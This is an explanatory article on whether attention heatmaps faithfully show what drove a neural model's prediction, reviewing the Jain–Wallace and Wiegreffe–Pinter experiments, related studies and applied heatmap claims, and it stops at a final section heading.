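# Attention heatmaps as misleading evidence of what drove a model's decision

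## What an attention heatmap is and what users take it to show

An attention heatmap colours the parts of an AI model's input, such as the words of a text or the regions of an image, by their attention weights, which are how heavily the model counted each part at one step of its computation. Developers of medical, driving and text-classification systems show these heatmaps beside a model's output to explain it, and users often take the brightest word or region to be the reason for the decision. Researchers have disputed that reading since at least 2019, when Jain and Wallace found in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different weights can often give the same prediction.

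### How a model computes attention weights

A model that processes text first turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then mixes some information from the other words into each vector. The resulting vector at position t is called the hidden state h_t. It corresponds to the word at that position, but it can carry information from the whole sentence.

Attention condenses the hidden states into a single vector. The model gives each hidden state a score s_t, using a formula whose constants it learned in training. The softmax function then converts the scores into weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

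α_t = exp(s_t) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_T)]

Every weight α_t lies between 0 and 1, and the T weights add up to 1. The model multiplies each hidden state by its weight and passes on the sum:

h_α = α_1·h_1 + α_2·h_2 + … + α_T·h_T

Attention, named after human attention, computes a weighted average, h_α. In a simple classifier, the last layer takes the dot product of h_α and a list of learned numbers θ, then maps the result to a value between 0 and 1 with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

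Suppose such a model rates the film review "a dull film", and the scores are 0 for "a", 2 for "dull" and 1 for "film". Softmax turns them into weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Let the hidden states be (0, 1), (4, 0) and (1, 2), which have far fewer dimensions than real ones. The weighted sum is then about (2.9, 0.6). With θ = (−1, −1), the output is σ(−3.5), or about 0.03, which means a 3% probability that the review is positive. A heatmap of this computation shows "dull" in a strong colour, "film" in a paler one and "a" almost white.

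Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, repeat the attention operation many times. Each position gets its own set of weights over all positions, so a text of N words yields an N × N table of weights. Each layer computes several such tables in parallel, one for each attention head. The model then applies the weights to value vectors, which it computes from the hidden states in another learned step.

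### From weights to a picture

For text, the designer attaches each attention weight to its word and picks a visual scale. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension for Epistemonikos, a platform where physicians search medical research. The extension classifies articles by type of study and marks the words of each abstract by attention weight. The researchers tried showing greater importance with a darker background, darker letters or a longer bar under the word.

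Heatmaps for images take more work, because the model computes weights for a coarse grid rather than for single pixels. The photograph-captioning model in *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) used a 14 × 14 grid of weights. The researchers enlarged the grid by a factor of 16 and blurred it, so the heatmaps' soft outlines come from the blurring. Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and treat each patch like a word. Many of them add an extra position, the class token, and compute the answer from its final vector. The heatmap then usually shows the weights that this position gives to the patches.

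The designer also has to decide which weights to show. In *An Interpretable Vision Transformer as a Fingerprint-Based Diagnostic Aid*, Lionts, Tomasdottir and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise two rare genetic disorders, Kabuki syndrome and Wiedemann-Steiner syndrome, from fingerprints. The model has three layers, four heads per layer and 196 patches plus the class token, so it computes about 466,000 attention weights for one image. The heatmap shows only 196 numbers, which the researchers obtained by averaging over all layers and heads. Carvallo and colleagues also averaged over heads, but used only the last layer. *An Interpretable Vision Transformer Framework for Automated Brain Tumor Classification* (2026) uses attention rollout, which multiplies the tables of successive layers to trace how information could flow from each patch to the class token. BertViz, an open-source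 tool described in the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), lets the user view attention at several scales.

These choices change the heatmap. If one of twelve heads gives a patch a weight of 0.9 and the other eleven give it 0, the average is 0.075, so the patch may look unremarkable even though one head attended almost entirely to it.

### The habit of reading weights as reasons

The practice of reading attention weights as a measure of importance is about as old as attention itself. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) added attention to a model that translated English into French. For each French word, the model computed weights over the English words, which the researchers printed as a greyscale grid. Where the model translated "European Economic Area", the bright cells ran backwards through the English phrase,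 matching French word order. They wrote that such plots show which source positions "were considered more important when generating the target word". Translation suits this reading unusually well, since most words have a counterpart in the other language and a bilingual reader can check the match.

Captions offer no such check, but Xu and colleagues presented their maps as a way to visualise what the model "sees" and used them to get an intuition for why it made mistakes. They supported this by reporting that the maps agreed very strongly with human intuition. This agreement is evidence that people find the maps convincing, but it leaves open whether the captions depended on the bright regions. By 2016 the view was common enough that Li and colleagues, whom Jain and Wallace quote, could write that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models".

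*Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, BADAS-2.0, a collision-warning system from the dashcam company Nexar. The model takes 16 frames of video and returns the probability that the filming car will be in a collision. To draw a heatmap for the largest version, the software takes attention weights from layers 12 to 20 of 24 and counts the frames nearest the alert more heavily. It averages the layers into a 16 × 16 grid, enlarges that to 256 × 256 pixels and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. If attention were spread evenly, each of the grid's 256 cells would get about 0.004. Because rescaling always puts the largest value at full brightness, a cell with 0.006 can look as bright as a cell with 0.6 in another clip.

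Goldshmidt and colleagues write that the heatmaps "localize which scene elements drive each prediction". To test the maps, they checked whether the brightest pixel fell inside the marked danger region in 1,894 clips. It did so in 52.4% of clips for the largest model and 72.1% for a smaller version, BADAS-2.0-Flash, both well above the 11.5% expected by chance. But the test compares the map with an annotator's view of the scene and doesn't measure what the collision probability depended on. The largest model predicts better than Flash on a benchmark of rare driving situations, with an F1 score (which combines missed and false alarms) of 0.964 against 0.938, although its brightest pixel misses the box almost half the time. It may draw on regions outside the box, or its map may be a poor record of what it uses, and the test cannot distinguish these possibilities.

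In their discussion of limitations, Goldshmidt and colleagues call the heatmaps "a post-hoc proxy". In its press release, however, Nexar tells customers that the heatmaps show "exactly what the model perceives and focuses on" and make its decisions auditable in regulated settings. The BADAS software package on PyPI, a public repository of Python code, can be set to produce heatmaps only once the risk score reaches a threshold (0.75 by default), so users may see the heatmap together with the alarm. A companion model, BADAS-Reason, takes the riskiest frame, with boxes derived from the attention weights, and generates a one-sentence description of the hazard and a short command for the driver. If the weights single out the wrong object, the description may well repeat the error.

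Medical researchers sometimes base findings on the same reading. Lionts and colleagues say their maps highlight the fingerprint regions that "most influenced the model's prediction". People with either syndrome tend to keep the raised fingertip pads that fetuses have. The maps were also bright outside these pads, so the researchers inferred that the diagnostic features extend beyond them. They do not report testing whether covering those regions would have changed the prediction. *DeepHistoViT* (2026), a paper on a classifier for cancer tissue, interprets its maps in much the same way.

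### Three claims behind one bright word

Jain and Wallace illustrate the user's inference with a film review that a model rated 0.01, meaning strongly negative. The heatmap shows the word "waste" in a strong colour, and they write that it is tempting to conclude that this word was largely responsible for the rating. The user infers from the strong colour that the model relied on the word, and from this that the word is the reason for the decision.

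It is one claim that a word is bright on the heatmap, another that the model relied on it, and a third that it was the reason for the decision. The brightness shows where the model placed weight, which is true by construction if the reader knows which layers, heads and colour scale the designer chose. Relying on the word means that the output depended on it. Calling the word the reason for the decision usually also means that the decision would have been different without it. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao et al., 2025) sorts explanation methods along roughly these lines, into those that capture correlations, those that modify something and analyse the outcome, and those that simulate alternative inputs. An attention heatmap fits best in the first group because it comes from a single unmodified run.

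Showing that an output depends on something requires changing that thing and measuring the effect. Leave-one-out importance is how much the output changes when one feature, such as a word, is removed. Jain and Wallace calculate it as half the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities. With two classes, this equals the size of the change in either probability.

The three-word review shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. For simplicity, assume that deleting a word leaves the scores and hidden states of the others unchanged, which a real model would not guarantee. The output rises from 0.030 to 0.079 without "dull", falls to 0.026 without "film", and falls to 0.023 without "a". The output does depend most on "dull", as the heatmap suggests. But deleting "a" changes the output more than deleting "film", even though "film" has more than twice the weight.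 And "dull" did not decide the classification, since the model would still classify the review as negative without it.

Gradient importance is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes very slightly. A word cannot change slightly, so the calculation uses the numbers that represent it. Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed while they compute this rate. Gradients and deletion can disagree. In a review that contains both "awful" and "terrible", deleting either word may hardly matter because the other remains, while the gradient for each may be sizeable. Jain and Wallace grant that neither measure is enough to explain a model, but each has a definite meaning, which makes it useful to compare attention weights with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists deletion, gradients and attention weights among several separate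 ways to produce the same sort of highlighting, so a user who sees only coloured words cannot tell which kind of score they represent.

A heatmap can convince people whether or not it correctly shows what the model's output depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. A heatmap is therefore faithful if the bright features are the ones the output depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

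A heatmap can help users make better decisions without containing any information about how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would trust the model when the heatmap looked sensible and distrust it when the heatmap looked odd, so they would rely on it mostly when it was right.

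### Grad-CAM and other heatmaps that look the same

Many image heatmaps do not come from attention weights at all. The best-known alternative is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for convolutional networks, an older family of image models that need not contain any attention. Such a network computes feature maps, grids of numbers that record where in the image a certain visual pattern occurs. The user first picks a class c, say "dog", with score y_c. Grad-CAM then takes the gradient of that score with respect to every cell of each feature map A_k and averages it over the map's Z cells:

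w_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂y_c/∂A_k,ij

The number w_k estimates how much feature map k matters for "dog". The heatmap is the sum of the feature maps, each multiplied by its w_k, with all negative values set to zero:

L_c = ReLU(Σ_k w_k·A_k)

A Grad-CAM map enlarged and laid over the photograph looks much like an attention heatmap, but it is specific to a class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM gives one map for "cat" and another for "dog". A classifier's attention weights from a single run are the same whichever class the user asks about. Grad-CAM also gives some information about how the class score responds to changes, but only very small ones in the feature maps of one chosen layer.

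The distinction is less clear in vision transformers, which lack the convolutional feature maps that Grad-CAM normally uses. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to such models. Designers can substitute the patch vectors from before the attention step, the vectors from after it, or the attention tables themselves, and each choice changes what the heatmap means mathematically. Most of the papers do not fully explain how they adapted the method. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label "Grad-CAM" whether a transformer's heatmap was computed using attention weights.

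## Changing a trained model's attention weights without changing its prediction

In 2019, Jain and Wallace tested whether a word highlighted on an attention heatmap can be taken as the reason for a model's decision. They trained small text models, changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of each model alone, and found that the prediction often hardly changed. The models were recurrent networks, which process text word by word and have since been largely replaced by transformers.

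### The models and the two requirements

The main model was a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), or BiLSTM. One half of the network reads the text forwards and the other reads it backwards. The hidden state at each word combines both readings, so it draws on the whole text. The hidden states then go through a single attention step and a final layer. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained models with an averaging encoder, in which each hidden state depends only on the word at its own position.

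Seven of the datasets were for classification. Five of them involved judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST and IMDB), finding tweets that mention side effects of drugs, separating hockey posts from baseball posts (part of 20 Newsgroups), and separating business news from world news. The other two contained hospital discharge summaries, which the models used to detect diabetes or to tell acute from chronic anaemia. Other models answered questions about CNN articles and the short artificial stories of bAbI, or decided whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). Most of the classifiers worked well, with F1 scores of, for example, 0.88 on IMDB and 0.94 on the newsgroup posts, so failed training alone does not explain the findings.

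Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of feature importance, such as gradients. Replacing them with different weights should also change the prediction, because otherwise a heatmap of the new weights would explain the prediction just as well as the original. Jain and Wallace tested the first expectation with one experiment and the second with two.

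### Comparing the weights with gradients and deletion

For every word of a test text, Jain and Wallace calculated gradient importance and leave-one-out importance. They then compared each ranking of the words with the ranking by attention weight, using a statistic called Kendall's τ. To compute it, take every possible pair of words and count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D). Leaving ties aside,

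τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. A τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on 68.5% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The table shows mean values from the May 2019 preprint. Where there are two numbers, the first is for texts of the first class and the second is for texts of the second class. The classes are negative and positive reviews for IMDB, and patients without and with the diagnosis for diabetes.

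| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| AG News | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
| Diabetes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

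With the BiLSTM, the agreement is modest on film reviews and close to zero on newsgroup posts. It is much stronger with the averaging encoder. Jain and Wallace suspect the BiLSTM's hidden states cause the difference, because the model computes its weights from vectors that any word may have influenced, while the heatmap displays those weights on the original words. The conference version of the paper has somewhat different numbers (0.44 and 0.43 on IMDB, 0.07 and 0.21 on 20 Newsgroups) but the same pattern.

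A low τ between two measures does not show which one is wrong. Jain and Wallace partly address this by reporting that gradients and deletion agree with each other better than either agrees with the BiLSTM's attention weights, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with five newer importance measures. On a BiLSTM trained on IMDB, the five correlated with one another at 0.56 to 0.94 and with attention at only 0.20 to 0.25, which supports the 2019 finding. On DistilBERT, a small transformer, they mostly did not agree even with one another. Two well-known measures, LIME and integrated gradients, had a τ of 0.11 on IMDB, about the same as either had with attention (0.13 and 0.18). If accepted measures disagree this much, their disagreement with attention is weak evidence against attention.

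Neely and colleagues also show that τ can be low when two heatmaps look alike. For one sentence from a film review, almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically", but the average τ between them was 0.01. The statistic counts every pair of words, including the many pairs of unimportant words whose order hardly matters to a reader. Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop judging attention by rank correlation.

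Measures can also be compared by masking the words that each one ranks highest and seeing how much worse the model does. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, did this with the BiLSTM and many of the datasets that Jain and Wallace had used. They masked a tenth of the words at a time, retrained the model after each step and ranked the remaining words again. A measure scores 0% if this harms the model no more than masking random words, and 100% if performance drops at once to the level of a fully masked text. On IMDB, attention scored 29.8% and input times gradient, which is closely related to Jain and Wallace's gradient measure, scored 28.4%. On SST, attention scored 15.7% and input times gradient 28.0%. On SNLI, attention scored 36.5% and input times gradient −10.7%, so masking the words that input times gradient ranked highest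 did less harm than masking at random. The weak correlations in the first experiment therefore show that attention and gradients rank words differently, but not that the gradient ranking is correct.

### Shuffling the weights

The other two experiments avoid this problem because they need no second measure of importance. They change the weights directly and look at the prediction. To express how far it moves, Jain and Wallace use the same quantity as for leave-one-out importance, the total variation distance (TVD):

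TVD(ŷ, ŷ′) = ½ · Σ_i |ŷ_i − ŷ′_i|

Here ŷ_i and ŷ′_i are the probabilities of class i before and after the change. The distance ranges from 0, when the two predictions are identical, to 1, when they put all their probability on different classes. If the probability of a positive review falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the distance is 0.05.

In the shuffling experiment, Jain and Wallace kept a text's hidden states fixed and randomly shuffled its attention weights among the positions. In the review "a dull film", for instance, the weight of 0.67 might move from "dull" to "a". They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, recomputed the prediction each time, and recorded the median distance from the original prediction.

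For many texts, the median change in prediction across shuffles was small, even when a single word had originally held most of the weight. A heatmap of such a text shows one or two bright words, but the model would have predicted much the same with the weight on other words. When a weight close to 1 lands on a random position, the output is close to what that position's hidden state would give alone. If the prediction barely changes in most shuffles, most positions must give nearly the same prediction on their own, which suggests that the encoder has spread the evidence over much of the text.

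### Searching for the most different weights

Random shuffles only sample the possible weights. In the third experiment, Jain and Wallace used optimisation to search for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but still gave almost the same output. They call these adversarial attention weights.

The search needs a measure of how different two sets of weights are, and Jain and Wallace chose the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It compares each set with the average of the two, m = (α + α′)/2:

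JSD(α, α′) = ½ · Σ_t α_t · ln(α_t/m_t) + ½ · Σ_t α′_t · ln(α′_t/m_t)

Any term with a weight of 0 counts as 0. Two identical sets have a divergence of 0. The maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets. A divergence near 0.69 therefore means that the two heatmaps highlight almost entirely different words.

For each text, the search looks for k sets of weights, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾, that lie far from the original weights α̂ and also far from each other:

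maximise Σ_i JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + [1/(k(k − 1))] · Σ_{i<j} JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to TVD(ŷ(x, α⁽ⁱ⁾), ŷ(x, α̂)) ≤ ε for every i

Here ŷ(x, α) is the model's prediction for text x when it uses the weights α. The tolerance ε was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers and small changes add up. Jain and Wallace replaced the strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding ε and let a standard optimiser adjust the weights. They then kept only the sets of weights that met the limit and recorded the largest divergence among them.

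On most datasets, the largest divergence the search found was close to the maximum of 0.69 for many texts. Jain and Wallace found only a weak tendency for the search to fail where the original weights were concentrated on a single word, though one might expect moving a large weight to matter more. Every dataset contained many texts in which one word had a high weight and a very different set of weights still gave effectively the same output.

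### How "waste" and "was" can give the same output

The main example in "Attention is not Explanation" is a strongly negative film review whose heatmap highlights "waste" in "what a waste of time". A search for alternative weights found a set that highlights "was" in "i was asking myself" instead, and the model's output stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the review's original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Kendall's τ between the rankings of its words by attention and by gradient was 0.29.

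In the preprint, Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. In the conference version, they replace this claim with a milder one, that other weights would have given an equivalent prediction. The milder claim is easier to defend, as a small calculation with made-up numbers shows.

In a classifier of this kind, the last layer multiplies the weighted average of the hidden states by the learned numbers θ. One can just as well multiply each hidden state by θ first and average afterwards. Each position then has a sentiment score c_t = θ·h_t, and the output is

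ŷ = σ(α_1·c_1 + α_2·c_2 + … + α_T·c_T)

These sentiment scores are different from the attention scores that go into the softmax. Suppose a text has the four words "movie", "was", "waste" and "time". The encoder has carried the meaning of "waste" into the hidden state at "was", so the two positions have the same strongly negative sentiment score.

| | movie | was | waste | time | Weighted sum | Output |
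|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment score | −1 | −4 | −4 | −3 | | |
| Weights A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | −3.8 | 0.022 |
| Weights B | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −3.8 | 0.022 |

One set of attention weights produces a heatmap that highlights "waste", and another produces one that highlights "was". The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights is 0.43, but the model's predictions are identical, with a total variation distance of 0.

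Replacing "waste" with a neutral word raises the score at its own position from −4 to −0.5. The score at "was" rises by the same amount, because the encoder no longer carries anything negative there. If the weights and the other two scores stay the same, both sets of weights give a weighted sum of −0.65, and the probability of a positive review rises from 2% to 34%. The prediction depends heavily on "waste" under either set of weights, although a user who saw the heatmap for weights B would conclude that the model had relied on "was".

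"Waste" may still have been important despite the second heatmap. That heatmap shows that a user cannot tell from the prediction alone which position has the large weight, and that a large weight on a position does not necessarily mean the word printed there mattered.

The formula also shows when different weights give the same output. Moving an amount δ of weight from position i to position j changes the weighted sum by δ·(c_j − c_i), which is zero when the two scores are equal. If the large weight had gone to "movie" instead, the sum would have been −1.4 and the output 0.20. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the corresponding condition for transformers, which is that moving weight between positions with equal value vectors does not change the result of the attention step. Even when that result changes, the prediction can stay the same if the later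 layers are insensitive to the difference.

The scores don't have to be equal, because several shifts of weight can cancel out. In a two-class model, new weights have to satisfy only two equations to keep the prediction exactly the same: the weights must add up to 1, and the weighted sum of the scores must not change. The IMDB reviews in the experiment average 179 words, each with its own weight, so many different sets of weights can usually satisfy both equations.

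The tolerance leaves even more room when the prediction is confident. An output of 0.01 corresponds to a weighted sum of about −4.6. With ε at 0.01, the new output can be anything up to 0.02, so every sum below about −3.9 passes. For a review that the model rates as very negative, the search can therefore use almost any positions with strongly negative scores.

### The exception of diabetes

The weights did matter for discharge summaries that the model classified as showing diabetes. Shuffling them changed the prediction greatly, and the search for alternative weights that preserved the prediction found only fairly similar ones. For the other summaries, it found very different weights. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are decisive evidence of the disease, and that the predicted probability drops considerably when those words are missing or get too little weight.

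The sentiment-score formula reproduces this asymmetry. Suppose the word "diabetic" has a score of +6 and every other word in the summary has −2. With a weight of 0.85 on "diabetic", the weighted sum is 4.8 and the predicted probability of diabetes is 0.992. Any alternative set of weights must put at least 0.75 on "diabetic" to keep the probability within 0.01 of that. In a summary without the word, all the scores are −2, so every set of weights gives a probability of 0.12.

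The exception doesn't appear in the correlations, where the mean τ between attention and gradients is lower for patients with diabetes (0.38) than for those without (0.47). The summaries average 1,858 words, so τ depends mostly on the order of words that have little influence. The exception is clearer in the masking test, where Madsen and colleagues gave attention a score of 66.5% on the diabetes dataset and 7.6% on the anaemia dataset, which comes from the same hospital records. So how much a heatmap reveals can depend on the task, even with the same type of model and kind of text.

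### Removing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also from 2019, Serrano and Smith removed attention weights instead of moving them. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some models combined words into sentence vectors and then applied attention to the sentences, while others applied it to all the words at once. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights in the last attention step to zero, scaled up the rest to add up to 1 again, and ran the final layer. This tests whether the weights reflect how important the hidden states are to that layer, which is a lower standard than reflecting how important the original words are.

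They first removed only the largest weight and compared the effect with removing a different, randomly chosen weight. The next table gives the share of test texts whose predicted class changed, for the models that applied attention to sentences and used a recurrent encoder.

| Dataset | Largest weight removed | Random other weight removed |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 14.4% | 3.6% |
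| Amazon | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 10.4% | 3.4% |

The sentence with the largest weight is clearly more important than a random one. Even so, in 86% to 91% of texts the model made the same decision without it, although these models typically weigh ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith point out that several sentences may each be enough to identify a topic, so the model may still have used the top sentence even when removing it left the decision unchanged. But the sentence was not necessary for that decision, and many users would take a bright colour to mean that it was.

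In *Reading Why* (2026), deleting the word that received the most attention changed the answer in 24% to 34% of 1,000 test examples, depending on the model. In about twice as many examples, there was at least one word whose deletion would have changed the answer. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends the use of attention weights in a model for legal cases by removing the sentences with the highest weights and checking how the predictions change. This check is informative only with a comparison, such as Serrano and Smith's random removals, because deleting any part of a text may change a prediction.

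Serrano and Smith then removed weights one after another, starting with the largest, until the decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, the decision should change after few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random order and with a ranking by gradient, meaning how quickly the model's probability for its chosen class rises as a given attention weight increases. A ranking that requires fewer removals to change the decision identifies a smaller set of hidden states that the decision needed.

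Ranking by attention often took fewer removals to change the decision than random order, but usually more than ranking by gradient. In all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In 10 of them, it needed fewer for more than half of the test texts. When models applied recurrent encoders and attention to whole texts, the decision often didn't change until a large share of several hundred words had been removed. In such cases, the few bright words on a heatmap leave out much of what supported the decision.

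The encoder also made a large difference. When Serrano and Smith used an encoder that mixes each word only with its two nearest neighbours on either side, decisions changed much sooner. Without any encoder they changed sooner still, and the attention ranking was about as good as the gradient ranking or better. On IMDB, removing the largest sentence weight changed 41.4% of decisions without an encoder and 14.4% with the recurrent encoder. This agrees with the higher correlations that Jain and Wallace found for the averaging encoder. In both studies, attention weights were a better guide to importance when each hidden state contained less information from other words.

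### Limits that the researchers state

Serrano and Smith studied only text classification and only the last attention step in each model. In many of their tests, they count an effect only if it changes the predicted class, so they may miss a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.60. They warn that other kinds of attention, including the multi-head attention of transformers, might behave differently.

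Jain and Wallace likewise tried only a few common forms of attention, mainly on recurrent networks, and left out tasks that produce text, such as translation. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) later changed attention in transformers that generate text by adding a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. This raised the average weight on these positions by 16% to 24%. Performance did not change in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B and showed signs of worsening in LLaMA-3.2-3B, while the effects in OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out. This is weaker evidence than the 2019 search because the shift was modest, and because Dangal and Shakya confirmed it only for words five positions apart but measured its effects over distances of 40 to 90.

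Jain and Wallace write that the gradient and deletion measures in their first experiment are not a ground truth, and that how strongly attention should correlate with them is subjective. They accept that noise from irrelevant words may lower τ, but doubt that this explains the whole result, since the same noise should also have lowered the correlations for the averaging encoder. They do not rule out that attention agrees well with the other measures on the few most important words.

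Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that a prediction may have more than one valid explanation. If a review contains two damning phrases, a heatmap that highlights either one could be correct but incomplete. They think the model should highlight both, but concede that others may be satisfied with a heatmap that shows sufficient evidence rather than all of it. Finally, the search can choose any weights, whereas a trained model computes them from the hidden states. The model's own attention step may therefore be unlikely to produce the alternative weights for any text, an objection that critics soon pressed.

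## Whether alternative heatmaps discredit the original one

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, argued that Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights do not discredit the original heatmap. They accepted the finding that attention correlates poorly with gradients and deletion, but criticized the experiments that replaced the weights. They ran four tests on six of Jain and Wallace's datasets, with the same kind of BiLSTM.

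### Why the weights cannot be swapped freely

Training adjusts the attention step together with the encoder and the last layer. The encoder learns to put useful information into the hidden states that will receive large attention weights, and the last layer learns to read the resulting averages. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that overwriting the attention weights by hand breaks this connection. The output then comes from parts that training never combined, so the new heatmap doesn't show another way the model could have reached its decision.

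The search also had a lot of freedom, because many sets of weights give the same output on a long review. Jain and Wallace searched separately for each review, so no single model had to produce all the weights they found. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling the weights disturbed the predictions more on the CNN questions, the most open-ended task. In the published question-answering examples, the search moved the weight to another occurrence of the correct word. Wiegreffe and Pinter find this unsurprising because a hidden state usually reflects the word at its own position.

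Their remaining objection is that attention scores provide "an explanation; not the explanation". The last layer may give the same output for many sets of attention weights, but the trained attention step computed one of them, and that set isn't meaningless just because others exist.

These objections do not refute the narrower finding that the last layer often returns nearly the same output for very different attention weights. The dispute is over what this implies about the weights the model actually computed.

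### Equal weights and retrained models

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that give every hidden state the same weight. The F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. It fell more on IMDB (0.902 to 0.879), anaemia (0.938 to 0.899) and diabetes (0.775 to 0.706). They dropped the two news datasets from their other tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and kept the short film reviews of SST, where the score fell from 0.831 to 0.822, as a borderline case.

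So the ease of finding alternative weights on the news datasets is weak evidence about attention in models that need it. But a model trained on newsgroup posts still produces a heatmap that highlights some words, and users can't tell from the heatmap that equal weights would have worked about as well.

The second test measured how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the model from eight random seeds, which set the numbers training starts from, and compared the resulting attention weights using the same divergence as Jain and Wallace (0 for identical weights, 0.69 for no overlap). The weights varied surprisingly little on SST. They varied widely on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights Jain and Wallace found for those summaries less remarkable.

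The same variation can also count against heatmaps. If retraining changes which words are highlighted but not the predictions, a user may wonder what the highlighting represents. In their joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) grant that high variance between seeds can be taken as evidence against attention as a faithful explanation. But each run produces a different model, and different models may rely on different words, so the heatmaps could disagree and all be correct.

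### A model trained to imitate the predictions with different weights

To meet their own objection about hand-edited weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model. Its goal was to give the same predictions as the original while computing attention weights as different as possible. For each text, training minimised the loss

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where a is the imitating model, b is the original, and TVD is the distance between their predictions. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new weights are from the old:

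KL(α_a ‖ α_b) = Σ_t α_a,t · ln(α_a,t / α_b,t)

The constant λ sets the relative importance of the two aims. With λ at 0.001, raising the KL divergence by 10 offsets a change of 0.01 in the prediction. The imitating model must compute its attention weights with its own attention step, using one set of parameters for all texts.

When λ was 0, so that the second model only had to match the predictions, its weights stayed close to the original ones, with a mean Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.04 to 0.10. Larger values of λ moved the weights further away. The table shows, for each dataset, the best classifier with a mean divergence above 0.4.

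| Dataset | F1, original model | F1, imitating model | Mean change in prediction (TVD) | Mean divergence of weights (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

A fully trained model can therefore classify as well as the original and produce quite different heatmaps. Madsen and colleagues say this experiment shows that the weights cannot change significantly without affecting performance, but the results don't support that. On IMDB, the mean divergence reached 0.615 at an F1 score of 0.905. The Diabetes results come closer to their description, since the score fell substantially, to 0.690, at a divergence of 0.646.

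Wiegreffe and Pinter contest how extreme the alternatives are. At a comparable divergence, the text-by-text search disturbed the predictions far less than the trained imitator did, and they call the impression the search gives "a considerable exaggeration". They illustrate this with a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". All the versions rate it positive with a probability above 0.998. The text-by-text search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained imitator gave several words weights above 0.1. Different weights were hardest to find for patients who have diabetes, as they had been for Jain and Wallace.

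### Learned weights as a guide for a simpler model

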